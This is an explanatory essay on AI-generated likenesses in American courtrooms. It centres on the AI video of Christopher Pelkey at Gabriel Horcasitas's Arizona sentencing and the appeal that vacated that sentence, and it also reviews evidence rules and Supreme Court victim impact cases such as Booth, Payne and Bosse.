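# AI-generated likenesses in court and the evidence on emotional persuasion

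## What a synthetic likeness is and how courts take in evidence

A synthetic likeness is an image, voice recording or video, made with artificial intelligence (AI) and openly presented as such by its maker, in which a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. Families and lawyers have begun to bring such likenesses into American courtrooms. In the best-known example, from Arizona, Gabriel Horcasitas had shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road rage incident. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's relatives played a video in which an AI-made Pelkey spoke to the court. In September 2026 an appeals court threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on the video. The appeals judges found no earlier Arizona case on the point, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Whether other courts should admit such videos therefore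 depends largely on older law about emotional evidence and on what psychologists have learned about its effects.

### Four kinds of AI media in court

A synthetic likeness takes little raw material. One program animates a face from a photograph, another copies a voice from a recording, and the maker joins the two to a script. Kim (2025) reported in *After an Arizona man was shot* that the makers of the Pelkey video worked from a video about four and a half minutes long, the photograph from his funeral and a text by his sister. So a living person normally chooses the words, and that person may well care about the outcome of the case.

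News reports often confuse such likenesses with three other things. The most familiar is the deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered recording that someone presents as genuine. The same file could be either, depending on what the party offering it tells the court. Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Superior Court of California dealt with deepfakes in 2025, in a civil suit by Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer and were asking to win without a trial. They had submitted videos as the testimony of a witness. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes Kolakowski's description of the speaker as monotone and "generally robotic". One file's metadata listed the camera as an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. But eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Kolakowski pointed out that Apple's own AI features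 require an iPhone 15 Pro and iOS 18. Kolakowski ended the suit, a penalty that lawyers call a terminating sanction.

An AI-enhanced recording starts from real footage. In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington murder case, a bystander's phone had recorded ten seconds of a 2021 shooting, and the unaltered clip was already in evidence. The defense also wanted to show the jury an enhanced version. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a law firm's account of the ruling, explains that the defense expert had used an AI editing tool to reduce motion blur and blocky edges. Such a tool sharpens a picture by adding detail the camera never recorded, and a juror cannot tell the added detail from the original. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version. In the ruling, which Gizmodo quoted, he objected to the tool's "opaque methods" and expected that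 arguing about them would require a "trial within a trial".

An avatar can also present a party's argument. In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, got permission from a New York appeals court to play a prerecorded video of his argument. A smiling young man in a sweater appeared on the screen and began to speak. Within seconds a judge asked who the man was, and Dewald explained that he had generated him. In *A man who used an AI avatar in court*, Neumeister (2025) describes how the judge had the video switched off, complained of being misled and let Dewald continue in person. The video was argument, not evidence, and the judge objected because Dewald had not said what it was. Dewald had first tried to make a replica of himself but ran out of time. A replica would at least have looked like the person whose argument it was presenting.

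### Trial and sentencing

A criminal trial determines whether the defendant committed the crime. In a jury trial, the judge decides which exhibits the jury may see, and the jury decides what they prove. When one side offers an exhibit, the other may object, and the judge rules, with the jury out of the room if necessary. If the system works, jurors never see the exhibits the judge excludes.

Sentencing comes after a conviction, and in most cases a judge alone chooses the punishment within a range that the legislature has set. (Juries usually decide whether to impose the death penalty, and in a few states they set other sentences too.) When a judge sets the sentence, the same person also decides whether a video is proper evidence. A judge who concludes that it is improper has generally watched it by then, and must try to choose a sentence as if they had not seen it.

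Sentencing courts also hear victim impact statements, which describe who the victim was and what harm the crime did. When the victim is dead, relatives and friends usually give the statement. Some states have loose rules about its form. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) noted that Arizona law allows considerable flexibility. A family there may well assume that a video is as acceptable as a letter.

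Most of the rules that govern evidence at trial don't apply at sentencing. Federal Rule of Evidence 1101(d), as given in Justia's *Rule 1101*, exempts sentencing from all the evidence rules except those on privilege, which protect confidences such as a client's conversations with a lawyer. Bail decisions, search warrants and grand jury proceedings are also exempt. (States have their own rules, many of them built on the federal model.) The usual justification is partly that a trial decides the narrow question of what happened, while a sentence depends on the offender's whole history and the harm done, so the judge needs more information, from less strictly vetted sources. It is also that a judge, unlike a juror, is supposed to have the training to give weak or inflammatory material no more weight than it deserves. This second claim is about psychology, and researchers can test it.

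The exemption has consequences for defendants. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Tony Breedlove* (2011), the defendant argued on appeal that prosecutors had used an old stolen-mail conviction against him in breach of Rule 404(b), which restricts the use of a person's past misdeeds. The court rejected the argument because Rule 404(b) does not apply at sentencing.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process still applies where evidence rules do not, and it bars a court from making a hearing fundamentally unfair. Courts also expect the material behind a sentence to be reasonably trustworthy. A federal appeals court held in 1998 that a sentencing judge may use evidence that would be inadmissible at trial if it has "sufficient indicia of reliability to support its probable accuracy", a phrase quoted in Punch and Jurists' note on the case, *U.S. v. Robinson* (1998). These standards are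 much less precise than the trial rules. They do not specify in advance which videos a judge must refuse, and a defendant will often invoke them on appeal, after the sentence.

Admitting an exhibit at trial requires a formal ruling, but at sentencing "admit" often means only that the judge watched something and took it into account. Pelkey's sister told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that the video "was not offered as evidence". That is a fair description of the procedure, but a judge can still rely on something that nobody formally offered.

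### How judges weigh an exhibit

Suppose a man on trial for robbing a shop says he was somewhere else. A recording from the camera above the till has high probative value, which means that it helps a great deal to decide a question properly before the court, in this case who the robber was. A photograph of the shopkeeper's daughter in tears has almost none, because nobody disputes that the robbery was frightening. But the photograph could cause unfair prejudice, which means that it may lead the jury to decide on an improper ground, such as pity for the girl or anger on her behalf. The recording will do the defendant far more damage than the photograph, but that damage isn't unfair, because it comes from what the recording proves.

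Under Rule 403 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024), a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of a related harm such as misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its probative value. Because the danger must "substantially" outweigh that value, close calls go in favor of letting the jury see the evidence.

At sentencing, the same photograph has more probative value because the harm to the shopkeeper's family is now one of the questions before the court. The distress it causes is also hard to separate from the information it gives. Much of the difficulty with emotional material at sentencing comes from this, since a judge cannot simply exclude grief when it is part of what the court has to consider.

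The camera recording is also substantive evidence, which jurors may weigh as proof of a fact. A floor plan that the prosecutor draws to help jurors follow the clerk's testimony is an illustrative aid, which helps them understand other evidence but proves nothing by itself. Lawyers have often confused the two. Goins (2024), in *New Federal Rule of Evidence 107*, a law school's guide for bar candidates, describes telling them apart as a frequent problem, and a federal rule on illustrative aids took effect in December 2024 partly to address it. The aids have also become more elaborate. Glover, Patel and Yu (2025), in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, list computer simulations alongside diagrams and models, and a lifelike enough simulation may look to a juror very much like a recording.

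Before the jury sees the camera footage, the prosecutor must authenticate it by showing that it is what the prosecutor says it is. The shop's manager might testify that it came from the camera above the till on the night in question. Furman (2025), writing as chair of the committee that drafts the federal rules, calls this standard "a mild one" in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. A reasonable person must be able to believe that the item is what its proponent claims. The report distinguishes authenticity from reliability and sets a considerably higher bar for reliability.

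Authentication is the natural defense against deepfakes, but it does almost nothing about a synthetic likeness. If a woman tells the court, "I made this video with AI, and in it my brother says what I believe he would have said," the video is exactly what she says it is. Any objection to showing it must therefore rest on something other than authenticity.

### Emotional force and false attribution

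Critics raise two objections to AI-generated likenesses in court. The first is that a likeness moves people too much. The face and voice of a dead man who seems alive may stir a judge or jury far more than the same message on paper, without telling them anything more about the crime or its effects. The second concerns attribution, meaning whose words or thoughts an exhibit is supposed to convey. A likeness credits a person with words that the person never said, and this objection applies even if no one in the courtroom is moved.

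Horcasitas argued on appeal that the recreation gave imagined statements both undue emotional weight and an air of authenticity, as Brown (2026) summarizes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*. Either effect can occur without the other. A tribute video, a montage of real photographs and footage from a victim's life that is often set to music, can bring a courtroom to tears without inventing any words. A stiff, badly animated likeness reading two sentences in a flat voice might move no one and still misrepresent who was speaking. If the victim's sister says in her own voice that she thinks her brother would have forgiven the man who shot him, she may move the judge a good deal, but the judge knows the opinion is hers.

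The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the worry is emotional force, a court can cut the length, remove the music, or give jurors a limiting instruction, which is a direction to use an item for one purpose only or to give it no weight. These steps don't change who appears to be speaking. If the worry is attribution, the obvious remedy is to have the author deliver the script under the author's own name, which could leave a very moving speech unchanged.

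A viewer who reads a notice that AI made the video might accept that the footage is not real but still believe that the opinions are the dead man's. How clear a credit has to be is open to dispute. In the Arizona appeal, the state argued that the video was plainly credited as the sister's work, but the court was not persuaded, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

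The objections can also reinforce each other. Forgiveness from a victim probably carries more weight than a sister's guess that he would have forgiven, so some of the likeness's emotional force may come from the misattribution. Empirical research could measure how much, but it could only partly settle whether it is wrong to credit a dead man with a speech he never gave.

### What experiments, records and opinions can show

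In a mock jury study, volunteers read or watch a case and give a verdict or sentence, while the researchers vary one feature between groups. Because volunteers are assigned to groups at random, a clear difference in the average sentence can be attributed to that feature rather than to the facts of the crime. To test the two objections, researchers could give the same script to a sister reading aloud, an actor and an AI likeness of the victim, then ask viewers what sentence they would impose and whose views they thought they had heard. These studies are less realistic than a trial because the volunteers may have spent only twenty minutes on a summary, their decisions send nobody to prison, and many studies leave out group deliberation. Results from lay people also may not hold for judges.

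Sentencing records show how real judges sentenced real defendants, which experiments do not, but victim statements are not randomly assigned to cases. Families may be more likely to speak after the worst crimes, which judges punish more heavily anyway, so longer sentences in cases with victim statements would not show that the statements lengthened them. Researchers can adjust for the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's criminal history, but only as far as the files record them. Courts have seen too few synthetic likenesses for researchers to make even this comparison.

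A court opinion is the best source on what the law allows, and it gives the judges' reasons for their ruling on an exhibit, but it is a poor measure of how much the exhibit influenced the outcome. Bot Mutiny quotes a passage in which the Arizona panel acknowledged that the record did not show precisely how the video had factored into the sentence, while holding that there was "no question it played a role". That was enough to require a new sentencing, but it does not establish how many months, if any, the video added.

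## The Arizona sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas and its reversal

### The shooting and the two trials

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, 37, in November 2021 after a quarrel that began at a red light. Pelkey had cut in front of Horcasitas, who honked. According to Balls & Strikes, a site that publishes commentary on the courts, Pelkey then got out, walked toward Horcasitas and threw up his hands. Horcasitas shot him in the chest, and doctors pronounced him dead at the hospital.

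Two juries heard the case. The first trial began in March 2023 and ended in guilty verdicts, which did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. The second began on March 11, 2025, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals' docket in *State v. Horcasitas* (2026). The jurors rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defense, as Brown notes, and convicted him of reckless manslaughter, which roughly means killing someone by knowingly taking a grave risk, without necessarily intending to kill.

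Horcasitas claimed self-defense at both of his trials, which put Pelkey's conduct in dispute as well as his own. Pelkey's family had been through both trials, and one line of the video they later made reads like a reply to them.

### The script and the video

Stacey Wales, Pelkey's sister, wrote the script herself, without a language model. She made the video with her husband, who works in technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) repeated her account of their one goal, "to humanize Chris and to make a judge feel". In another interview she said, "Our goal was to make the judge cry." PetaPixel reports that her husband warned the result would be "flat and hokey" without the right script, and that he refused to let the video out if it wasn't authentic. By authentic he presumably meant true to the man they remembered, whereas the appeals judges later cared about whether the words were Pelkey's.

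Wales told the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, about the video only the night before the hearing. Kim reported that Gattuso hesitated because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court and feared it would be received badly. After watching it, she thought the court should see it. She expected it to affect everyone in the room, "including the shooter", because its message was forgiveness. Relatives who speak at a sentencing usually hope to move the judge, and the law allows them to try, so none of this is damning.

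Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, complained that nobody had told the defense in advance that AI would be used, according to a report carried by KVIA.

The figure on the screen had a long red beard and wore a green hat and a hoodie. Wales had it begin by disclosing that it was a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. She also included real footage of her brother. The figure called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, and "not how the courtroom portrayed" him. That line reads like a response to the trials, and it became a problem on appeal.

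The figure also addressed Horcasitas by name, saying it was a shame they had met that day in those circumstances. "In another life we probably could have been friends," it said. It then said it believed in forgiveness and in a God who forgives, and added, in the version Futurism printed, "I always have. And I still do." Anyone who knew Pelkey well could have vouched for "I always have", but "I still do" attributes a present opinion to a man who had been dead for more than three years.

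### The hearing on May 1, 2025

Before Wales played the video, Judge Todd Lang of the Maricopa County Superior Court had received written statements about her brother from nearly 50 people. Ten had spoken in court during a slideshow with pictures of Pelkey and his family, according to *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025). Pelkey's brother had also read aloud a statement that Pelkey wrote, so the court had heard some of Pelkey's own words apart from the video.

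Lang said from the bench, "I loved that AI." He felt that it was "genuine" and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" fitted the character he had heard about that day. He added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." The family had asked for the maximum, and Lang acknowledged the difference. News-Press NOW reported that he told them, "You allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it."

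These remarks are hard to reconcile. When Lang said "as you saw it", he was acknowledging that the family composed the speech. But when he said "his obvious forgiveness" and "I didn't hear him asking", he treated the speech as Pelkey's own. The comment about the maximum sentence is odder, because Lang was remarking on Pelkey's silence about a subject that Wales had left out of a script. If he had kept her authorship firmly in mind, he would have had little reason to notice what the likeness did not ask for.

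Prosecutors had requested 9 years and the defense 7. Lang imposed 10.5, saying, "That's more than the State asked for." ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, relying on a local television station, reported that the sentence was one year longer than prosecutors had requested. The appeals court's opinion gives their request as 9 years, so the difference was a year and a half.

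The reports that called Horcasitas's 10.5-year sentence the maximum were right. In Arizona, 10.5 years is the presumptive term for this conviction, the one a judge gives when there is no reason to raise or lower the sentence. To go higher, a judge needs aggravating factors, which are facts that make the offense worse than usual. The State had alleged none, so the presumptive term Lang imposed was also the longest available.

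### The appeal and the missing objection

Horcasitas filed his notice of appeal the same day. The appeal was on hold for more than two months in 2025 while the trial court and the parties settled what belonged in the record, and the opening brief was not filed until February 2026. The State responded in May. The victims also responded, in a separate brief filed by Gattuso, so the family could defend its own video before the appeals court.

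A panel of three judges, D. Steven Williams, Anni Hill Foster and David Weinzweig, upheld the conviction and vacated the sentence in an opinion issued on September 30, 2026 (*State v. Horcasitas*, No. 1 CA-CR 25-0191).

Horcasitas had not objected when the video played. Courts expect an objection at the time so that the judge can correct the problem. Lang, for example, might have stopped the video and asked Wales to read the script herself. A defendant normally cannot stay silent and then raise the complaint after a disappointing sentence. The panel therefore reviewed only for fundamental error. Under this demanding standard, a defendant must show that a mistake was grave enough to undermine the fairness of the hearing and that it harmed him.

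The lack of notice that Lamm complained about partly explains why he didn't object at the time. A lawyer who has never seen an exhibit has to improvise an objection, here in front of a grieving family and on a point that no Arizona appeals court had considered. But the disclosure came in the video's opening lines, and Lamm could have objected then. The panel still reversed, under the harder standard that applies without a timely objection. A defendant who objects in time to a similar video should find it easier to win a reversal.

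### The State's case for reliability

Because most evidence rules do not apply at sentencing, Horcasitas relied on due process, and much of the dispute was about whether the video was reliable enough for a judge to use. The State argued that the script reflected what Wales "believed" her brother "would have said", that the two had been close, and that the script was consistent with the statement Pelkey had written. Mealey's reported that the State and the victims also argued that the video was no different from others that families show at sentencings.

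This is a respectable argument that Wales had guessed well. Close siblings often know each other's minds, and few families have something the dead person wrote to check the guess against. But Pelkey wrote his statement before Horcasitas shot him, so it could support only the claim that he believed in forgiveness in general, not that he forgave Horcasitas for the shooting, which was the part of the video Lang singled out.

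Relying on the written statement raises a further difficulty. Insofar as it already conveyed Pelkey's outlook, the court had that outlook from his brother. The video added a face, a voice and a message addressed to Horcasitas, and of these the message had the least evidence to support it.

### Real footage and invented speech

To decide whether the AI video went too far, the panel turned to *State v. Rose*, a 2013 decision in which the Arizona Supreme Court considered photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to the line. "The AI video crossed that line," the panel wrote. It distinguished the two by their basis in fact rather than by how sad they were. The photographs had captured a real moment, while the video "does not reflect actual events" and offers thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

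The judges had no objection to the real footage that Wales had cut into the same video. If emotional force alone had been the problem, they would have had to address how moving the real clips were.

The headline of Gault's article presents "undue emotional weight" as the court's finding about the video, but the phrase comes from Horcasitas's argument. The panel's own reasons for calling the video unreliable concerned its invented content and whose views it presented. The panel considered the video's effect on Lang later, when it asked whether the mistake had harmed Horcasitas.

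### Attribution and the disclaimer

The panel wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and Pelkey's own voice and opinions. If Wales tells a judge that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, the judge can ask how she knows, how well she and her brother got on, and what she hopes to gain by saying so. When the video shows her brother saying it in the first person, the judge has no obvious person to ask.

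Wales had disclosed the use of the technology, and the State relied on that disclosure. The panel answered, "No disclaimer could cure that error," pointing to the figure's claim to be a true representation of Pelkey. The part of the disclosure that Bot Mutiny quotes concerned the source of the picture and the voice, and the figure gave it in the imitation of Pelkey's voice.

Lang knew he was watching AI, since he called it that, yet he spoke of "his obvious forgiveness". This illustrates the panel's point well, because a trained judge with accurate information still credited the dead man with the speech. The phrase "as you saw it" is some evidence against that reading. One judge's loose phrasing cannot establish how viewers in general respond to a disclosure; that would take experiments.

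How far the sentence about disclaimers reaches is less clear. On a narrow reading, the panel objected only to a script that claimed to be a true representation, so a script with a more modest claim and a plain statement of authorship might be acceptable. The broad reading is that no likeness should deliver a relative's words as the victim's own, even with a disclaimer. The broad reading seems better, because the remark about interpretive distance applies equally to both kinds of script. Brown's summary also supports it, since it identifies the fault as presenting the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. But the panel considered only one video, which did claim to be a true representation, and a lawyer with a more modest video will surely point out the difference.

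The panel published its opinion, so trial judges in Arizona have to follow it, and a family there would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. The outcome also went against some early expectations. In May 2025 Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo who studies AI in litigation, told Kim that she saw no major legal or ethical issues, because the video was shown to a judge rather than a jury and nobody had submitted it as evidence "per se". Both points were correct, but the panel still overturned the sentence.

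### How the panel found prejudice

Horcasitas still had to show that the error hurt him. The panel concluded from Lang's remarks that the video had influenced him, though the panel could not tell precisely how. The court held that Lang's consideration of the video had "so prejudiced Horcasitas as to render the sentencing procedure fundamentally unfair".

This is the most contestable step in the reasoning. An exhibit can influence a judge in either direction, and the parts of the video Lang mentioned were, if anything, favorable to Horcasitas: the victim forgave him and did not ask for the maximum. A reasonable defense of the panel is that due process entitles a defendant to a sentence based on reliable material, so relying on an invented speech harms him whichever way it influenced the judge. But this view requires very little proof once a judge has praised an exhibit aloud, and it may encourage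 judges to say less. If Lang had watched the same video without commenting, Horcasitas would have found it much harder to show that it played any role.

### Forgiveness and a sentence above the State's request

An AI-generated likeness of the victim appeared to forgive his killer, Gabriel Horcasitas. The judge was delighted with it, yet sentenced Horcasitas to eighteen months more than prosecutors had wanted.

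The video may not have affected the sentence. The 10.5 years were the standard term, the family had asked for the maximum, and many people had already told Lang what they had lost. He may have decided on the term before Wales played the video.

Alternatively, the video may have lengthened the sentence by making Pelkey more vivid. Wales wanted to humanize her brother, and his death may seem a greater loss to a judge who can picture him clearly. It may seem greater still if he was generous enough to forgive his killer. If so, the words of forgiveness would have hurt Horcasitas. Some of that effect could equally have come from the slideshow or the real footage, which the panel allowed.

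The video may even have made Lang more lenient without affecting the sentence, because he could not impose more than 10.5 years. If he had thought the crime deserved twelve years and the video had brought him down to eleven, he would have imposed 10.5 either way.

It is impossible to tell from the case which of these accounts is right, because nobody can observe what sentence Lang would have imposed without the video. Wales has said she meant to sway him, and he said he loved the video, but neither statement is a measure of its effect on the sentence. Lang's remarks are better evidence of whom he credited with the message, because he spoke of the forgiveness in Wales's script as Pelkey's.

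The resentencing will be a poor comparison for judging the video's effect. Gault reports that Lang, who has already seen the video, will preside again, and that Wales intends to give him the same message. If he imposes 10.5 years again, the video may not have affected the first sentence, or it may still be influencing him. A shorter sentence could result from the video's absence or from Lang being more cautious after a higher court corrected him.

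### The family's reply and the new hearing

Wales has said the family respects the ruling. She thinks the publicity has been unfair to Lang, who she says spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny notes that he refers to it several times in the excerpt of his remarks in the opinion. The clip that made Lang famous became public because Wales posted it on YouTube.

Wales still defends the aim of moving the judge. She told Gault that a family has to convey 37 years of life to a stranger in a two-hour hearing, and that nobody comes out of a movie complaining that it was too powerful. The first point is serious, but the second is weaker because a movie audience does not decide how long someone spends in prison. Wales also compared AI with photography, which she said American courts accepted only after about 15 years and five landmark cases. But a photograph is useful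 to a court largely because it records something that was there, and the panel objected to this video because it did not.

Under the ruling, the family can still show real footage of Pelkey, describe him and say what they think he would have wanted. Wales plans to repeat her own statement and then deliver the script's message, reading it herself if necessary. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." She believes this would be lawful, and the panel's reasoning supports her, since everyone in the room would see who was speaking. Her legal position would be even stronger if she introduced the words as her own belief about her brother.

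Wales has also filmed herself talking and laughing for nine minutes, in case her family ever needs clear audio of her voice (Michigan Public, 2025). The recording would allow a better copy of her, and it might be some evidence that she consented to one. But it would not include her opinion of a crime that had not happened yet, so a script written by her relatives would raise the same problem of attribution as the script she wrote for Pelkey.

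In early October 2026, the resentencing still had no firm date. Gault wrote that the new hearing would follow if the ruling held, and at that point the State could still ask the Arizona Supreme Court to review the ruling. The panel left the manslaughter conviction in place, so the new hearing will concern only the length of the sentence.

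## Court decisions on victim impact statements and tribute videos

American courts had debated the place of grief at sentencing for almost forty years when the Arizona panel ruled on the Pelkey video. Victim impact statements grew out of the victims' rights movement of the late 1970s. In 1982 Congress required them in the reports that federal judges receive before sentencing, as Justice John Paul Stevens recounted in a 2008 statement, and within a few years at least 36 states allowed them in some setting. The Supreme Court first ruled on them in a death penalty case, which matters because the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments limits how a jury may choose death far more tightly than how a judge may choose the length of a prison term.

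### The objections in Booth

In 1983 John Booth and Willie Reid robbed and murdered Irvin Bronstein, 78, and his wife Rose, 75, in their Baltimore home. Before Booth's sentencing, a state official interviewed four of the couple's relatives and wrote a victim impact statement. The couple's son, who had found the bodies at four in the afternoon, now woke at four every morning. A granddaughter had married two days after the bodies were found and attended the funerals instead of going on her honeymoon. Booth's lawyer tried unsuccessfully to exclude the statement, then asked the prosecutor to read it aloud rather than call the family, reasoning that live witnesses would inflame the jury more. The jury sentenced Booth to death for Mr. Bronstein's murder.

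In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the jury should not have heard the victim impact statement. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion distinguished the descriptions of the Bronsteins and their family's suffering, which made up most of the statement, from the family's opinions of the crime and the killers, such as the son's remark that his parents were "butchered like animals".

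Powell objected to the descriptions mainly because a murderer often knows nothing of the victim's family, so their suffering may have little to do with how culpable he was. The evidence also depends on luck, since some victims leave articulate children, some leave children who grieve as deeply but speak badly, and some leave nobody. Powell did not think a defendant's life should depend on that, or on whether his victim was a pillar of the community. Such evidence was also hard for a defendant to answer. He could cross-examine the daughter, but he would rarely be able to show that she had exaggerated her sleeplessness, and if he attacked the dead couple's reputation, the hearing would become a "mini-trial" about them.

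Powell thought the family's opinions could only inflame the jury. In a footnote, he made the same complaint about the official's closing summary, which put the family's pain into her own words. He worried that jurors might have taken it for the view of the State. This concern about attribution is a small part of an opinion mostly about relevance and emotion.

Justice Byron White argued in dissent that if the law may count unintended harm against a reckless driver, it may also do so against a murderer. He gave the example of two drivers who run the same red light equally recklessly, one of whom kills a pedestrian. Most people would punish that driver more, although both made the same choice.

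### Payne and the due process limit

White's view prevailed four years later. Pervis Tyrone Payne had stabbed Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter Lacie to death in Tennessee and nearly killed her son Nicholas, who was three. At sentencing, Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist testified to his good character and low IQ. The State called Nicholas's grandmother and asked her one question about how the murders had affected him. She said that he cried for his mother and sister and often asked her whether she missed "my Lacie". The prosecutor then told the jurors that Nicholas would one day want to know what kind of justice was done, and that their verdict would give him the answer.

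In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the death sentence and overrule the part of *Booth* that barred descriptions of the victim and the family's loss. Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued that courts had always measured crimes partly by the harm they did. He also thought the older rule was lopsided, because a defendant facing death may offer almost any evidence about his own life, while the State could not offer even "a quick glimpse of the life" he had ended. He answered the concern that such evidence is difficult to rebut by arguing that defendants often face awkward tactical choices, and that the rules of evidence assume the other side can cross-examine and call its own witnesses.

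That last reply works well enough for a grandmother, but nobody can cross-examine a synthetic likeness.

Justice David Souter, who agreed with Rehnquist, gave the better answer to Powell's argument about blame. A killer may not know his victim's name, but he knows that the victim is an individual whom other people probably love and depend on. The family's loss is therefore a risk he chose to run, even if he learns the details only in court. This argument seems right, and it justifies telling a jury about the loss, but it does not settle how the jury should be told.

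The Court kept a limit, under which evidence violates due process if it is "so unduly prejudicial that it renders the trial fundamentally unfair". Rehnquist gave no example of evidence that would go too far, and Stevens, who had dissented, later called Rehnquist's sentence "the beginning and end of the guidance" that lower courts received. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor came closest to explaining the limit when she wrote that the grandmother's few words surely did not inflame the jurors more than the facts of the stabbings had. If that is the test, a court can allow more emotional evidence when the crime is more horrible, and an exhibit like the Pelkey video would pose the greatest risk of unfair prejudice in a case like Horcasitas's, where the killing was quick and the facts were in dispute. O'Connor was also guessing about how jurors react, and researchers have since tested that guess with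 mock jurors.

O'Connor added that the Court was not saying states must admit victim impact evidence, or even that they should. It had only removed an automatic constitutional ban. States could still set stricter rules, and the tribute video cases differ partly because some states did.

### The family's opinions in capital cases

*Payne* did not overrule *Booth*'s ban on testimony from victims' relatives giving opinions about the crime, the defendant or the proper sentence, because nobody had given such opinions at Payne's trial. Rehnquist noted this in a footnote. Oklahoma's highest criminal court nevertheless concluded that *Payne* had overruled *Booth* entirely. When a jury convicted Shaun Michael Bosse of murdering Katrina Griffin and her two children, the State asked three of the victims' relatives to recommend a sentence. All three recommended death, and the jury agreed.

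In *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016), the Supreme Court vacated the Oklahoma judgment in an unsigned opinion because only the Supreme Court may overrule its own precedents. A jury deciding whether to impose a death sentence therefore still may not hear the family's opinions of the crime, the defendant or the punishment. This bar is not especially secure, because the Court did not say whether this part of *Booth* was correct, as Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, pointed out in a separate opinion.

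In a capital case, this bar would apply to a likeness in which the victim talks about the killer, once a court attributed the script to the person who wrote it. A sister who wrote the script would be giving the jury her opinion of the defendant in her brother's voice. A script like Stacey Wales's might arguably be allowed, since Powell was worried about inflaming jurors and forgiveness might calm them. The bar did not apply to Horcasitas's sentencing, which was not a capital case. Powell expressly left such cases open, and Pelkey's relatives were free to ask the judge for the maximum sentence, as they did.

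### Vividness as information and as prejudice

Rehnquist wanted jurors to see the victim as more than a "faceless stranger". Evidence does this by being vivid, but lawyers also object to vivid evidence as inflammatory. In their law review article *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice*, Bandes and Salerno argue that *Payne* left courts with no way to tell evidence that humanizes the victim from evidence that inflames the jury. If the purpose is to convey what a family has lost, a widow who breaks down on the witness stand is giving the jury relevant information. Judges usually point to the same kind of display when they find evidence prejudicial, so the objection to her testimony grows stronger the more effectively she conveys the loss.

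Judge Richard Matsch, who presided over the trial of the Oklahoma City bomber, Timothy McVeigh, tried to have the victims' families supply "facts, rather than the emotional impact". But the emotional impact was one of the facts, and Matsch later observed that the witnesses' need to share their pain had "rolled over everyone". A federal trial judge in Iowa could still hear the jurors sobbing four months after victim impact testimony in a capital case. That judge wondered whether *Payne* would have been decided the same way if the justices in the majority had ever sat through such testimony.

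Bandes and Salerno also point out that those justices read the grandmother's words in a transcript, treated them as information, and never explained why the jury needed to hear her say them in person. So there is no agreed account of what live testimony adds to a transcript. Without one, it is hard to say what a film adds to live testimony, or what an animated face adds to a film.

Courts can partly address this problem by asking where the emotional force comes from. A widow's tears are a response to the crime, so jurors can learn something about the harm from them. Music added by a video editor may move jurors just as much, but it gives them no information about the harm. The distinction is rough because some widows are better speakers than others, and Powell's complaint about luck still applies. Judges in the tribute video cases have nonetheless relied on something like this distinction,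 usually without putting it in those terms.

### Salazar's seventeen minutes

Pedro Salazar, a 16-year-old special-education student, helped kill Jonathon Bishop, who was 20, in a feud over drugs and a burglary. Bishop's father had compiled photographs into a video for his son's memorial service, and the prosecutor offered it to the jury at the punishment hearing. Salazar's lawyer had never seen the video and asked to watch it first. The judge immediately overruled him, apparently without having watched it either. The jurors saw all seventeen minutes and sentenced Salazar to 35 years.

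In *Salazar v. State* (2002), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that the trial judge was wrong to admit a video tribute to the murder victim, Bishop. It contained about 140 photographs, nearly half of them from his infancy and early childhood, set to two songs by Enya and Celine Dion's ballad from *Titanic*. Judge Cochran called it "a masterful portrait of a baby becoming a young man", but Salazar had "murdered an adult, not a child". Although every photograph was genuine, the montage could mislead jurors into feeling that he had killed the toddler pictured on a carousel.

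The court weighed the video's probative value against the danger of unfair prejudice, and considered how long it took to show and how much the State needed it. All four factors counted against the State. Both parents had already testified, briefly and well, and the prosecutor could have shown a few of the photographs during the father's testimony. Cochran wrote that a punishment hearing "is not a memorial service for the victim".

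Texas had argued that the music, though irrelevant, did not make the hearing fundamentally unfair. The court said this was the wrong test because Salazar's lawyer had objected under the state's evidence rules, including its version of Rule 403. Those rules exclude much evidence that due process would allow. Judge Keller, concurring in the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, thought an ordinary sentencing carried the same risk as a capital one, since in both the focus can shift from the defendant's culpability to the victim's worth.

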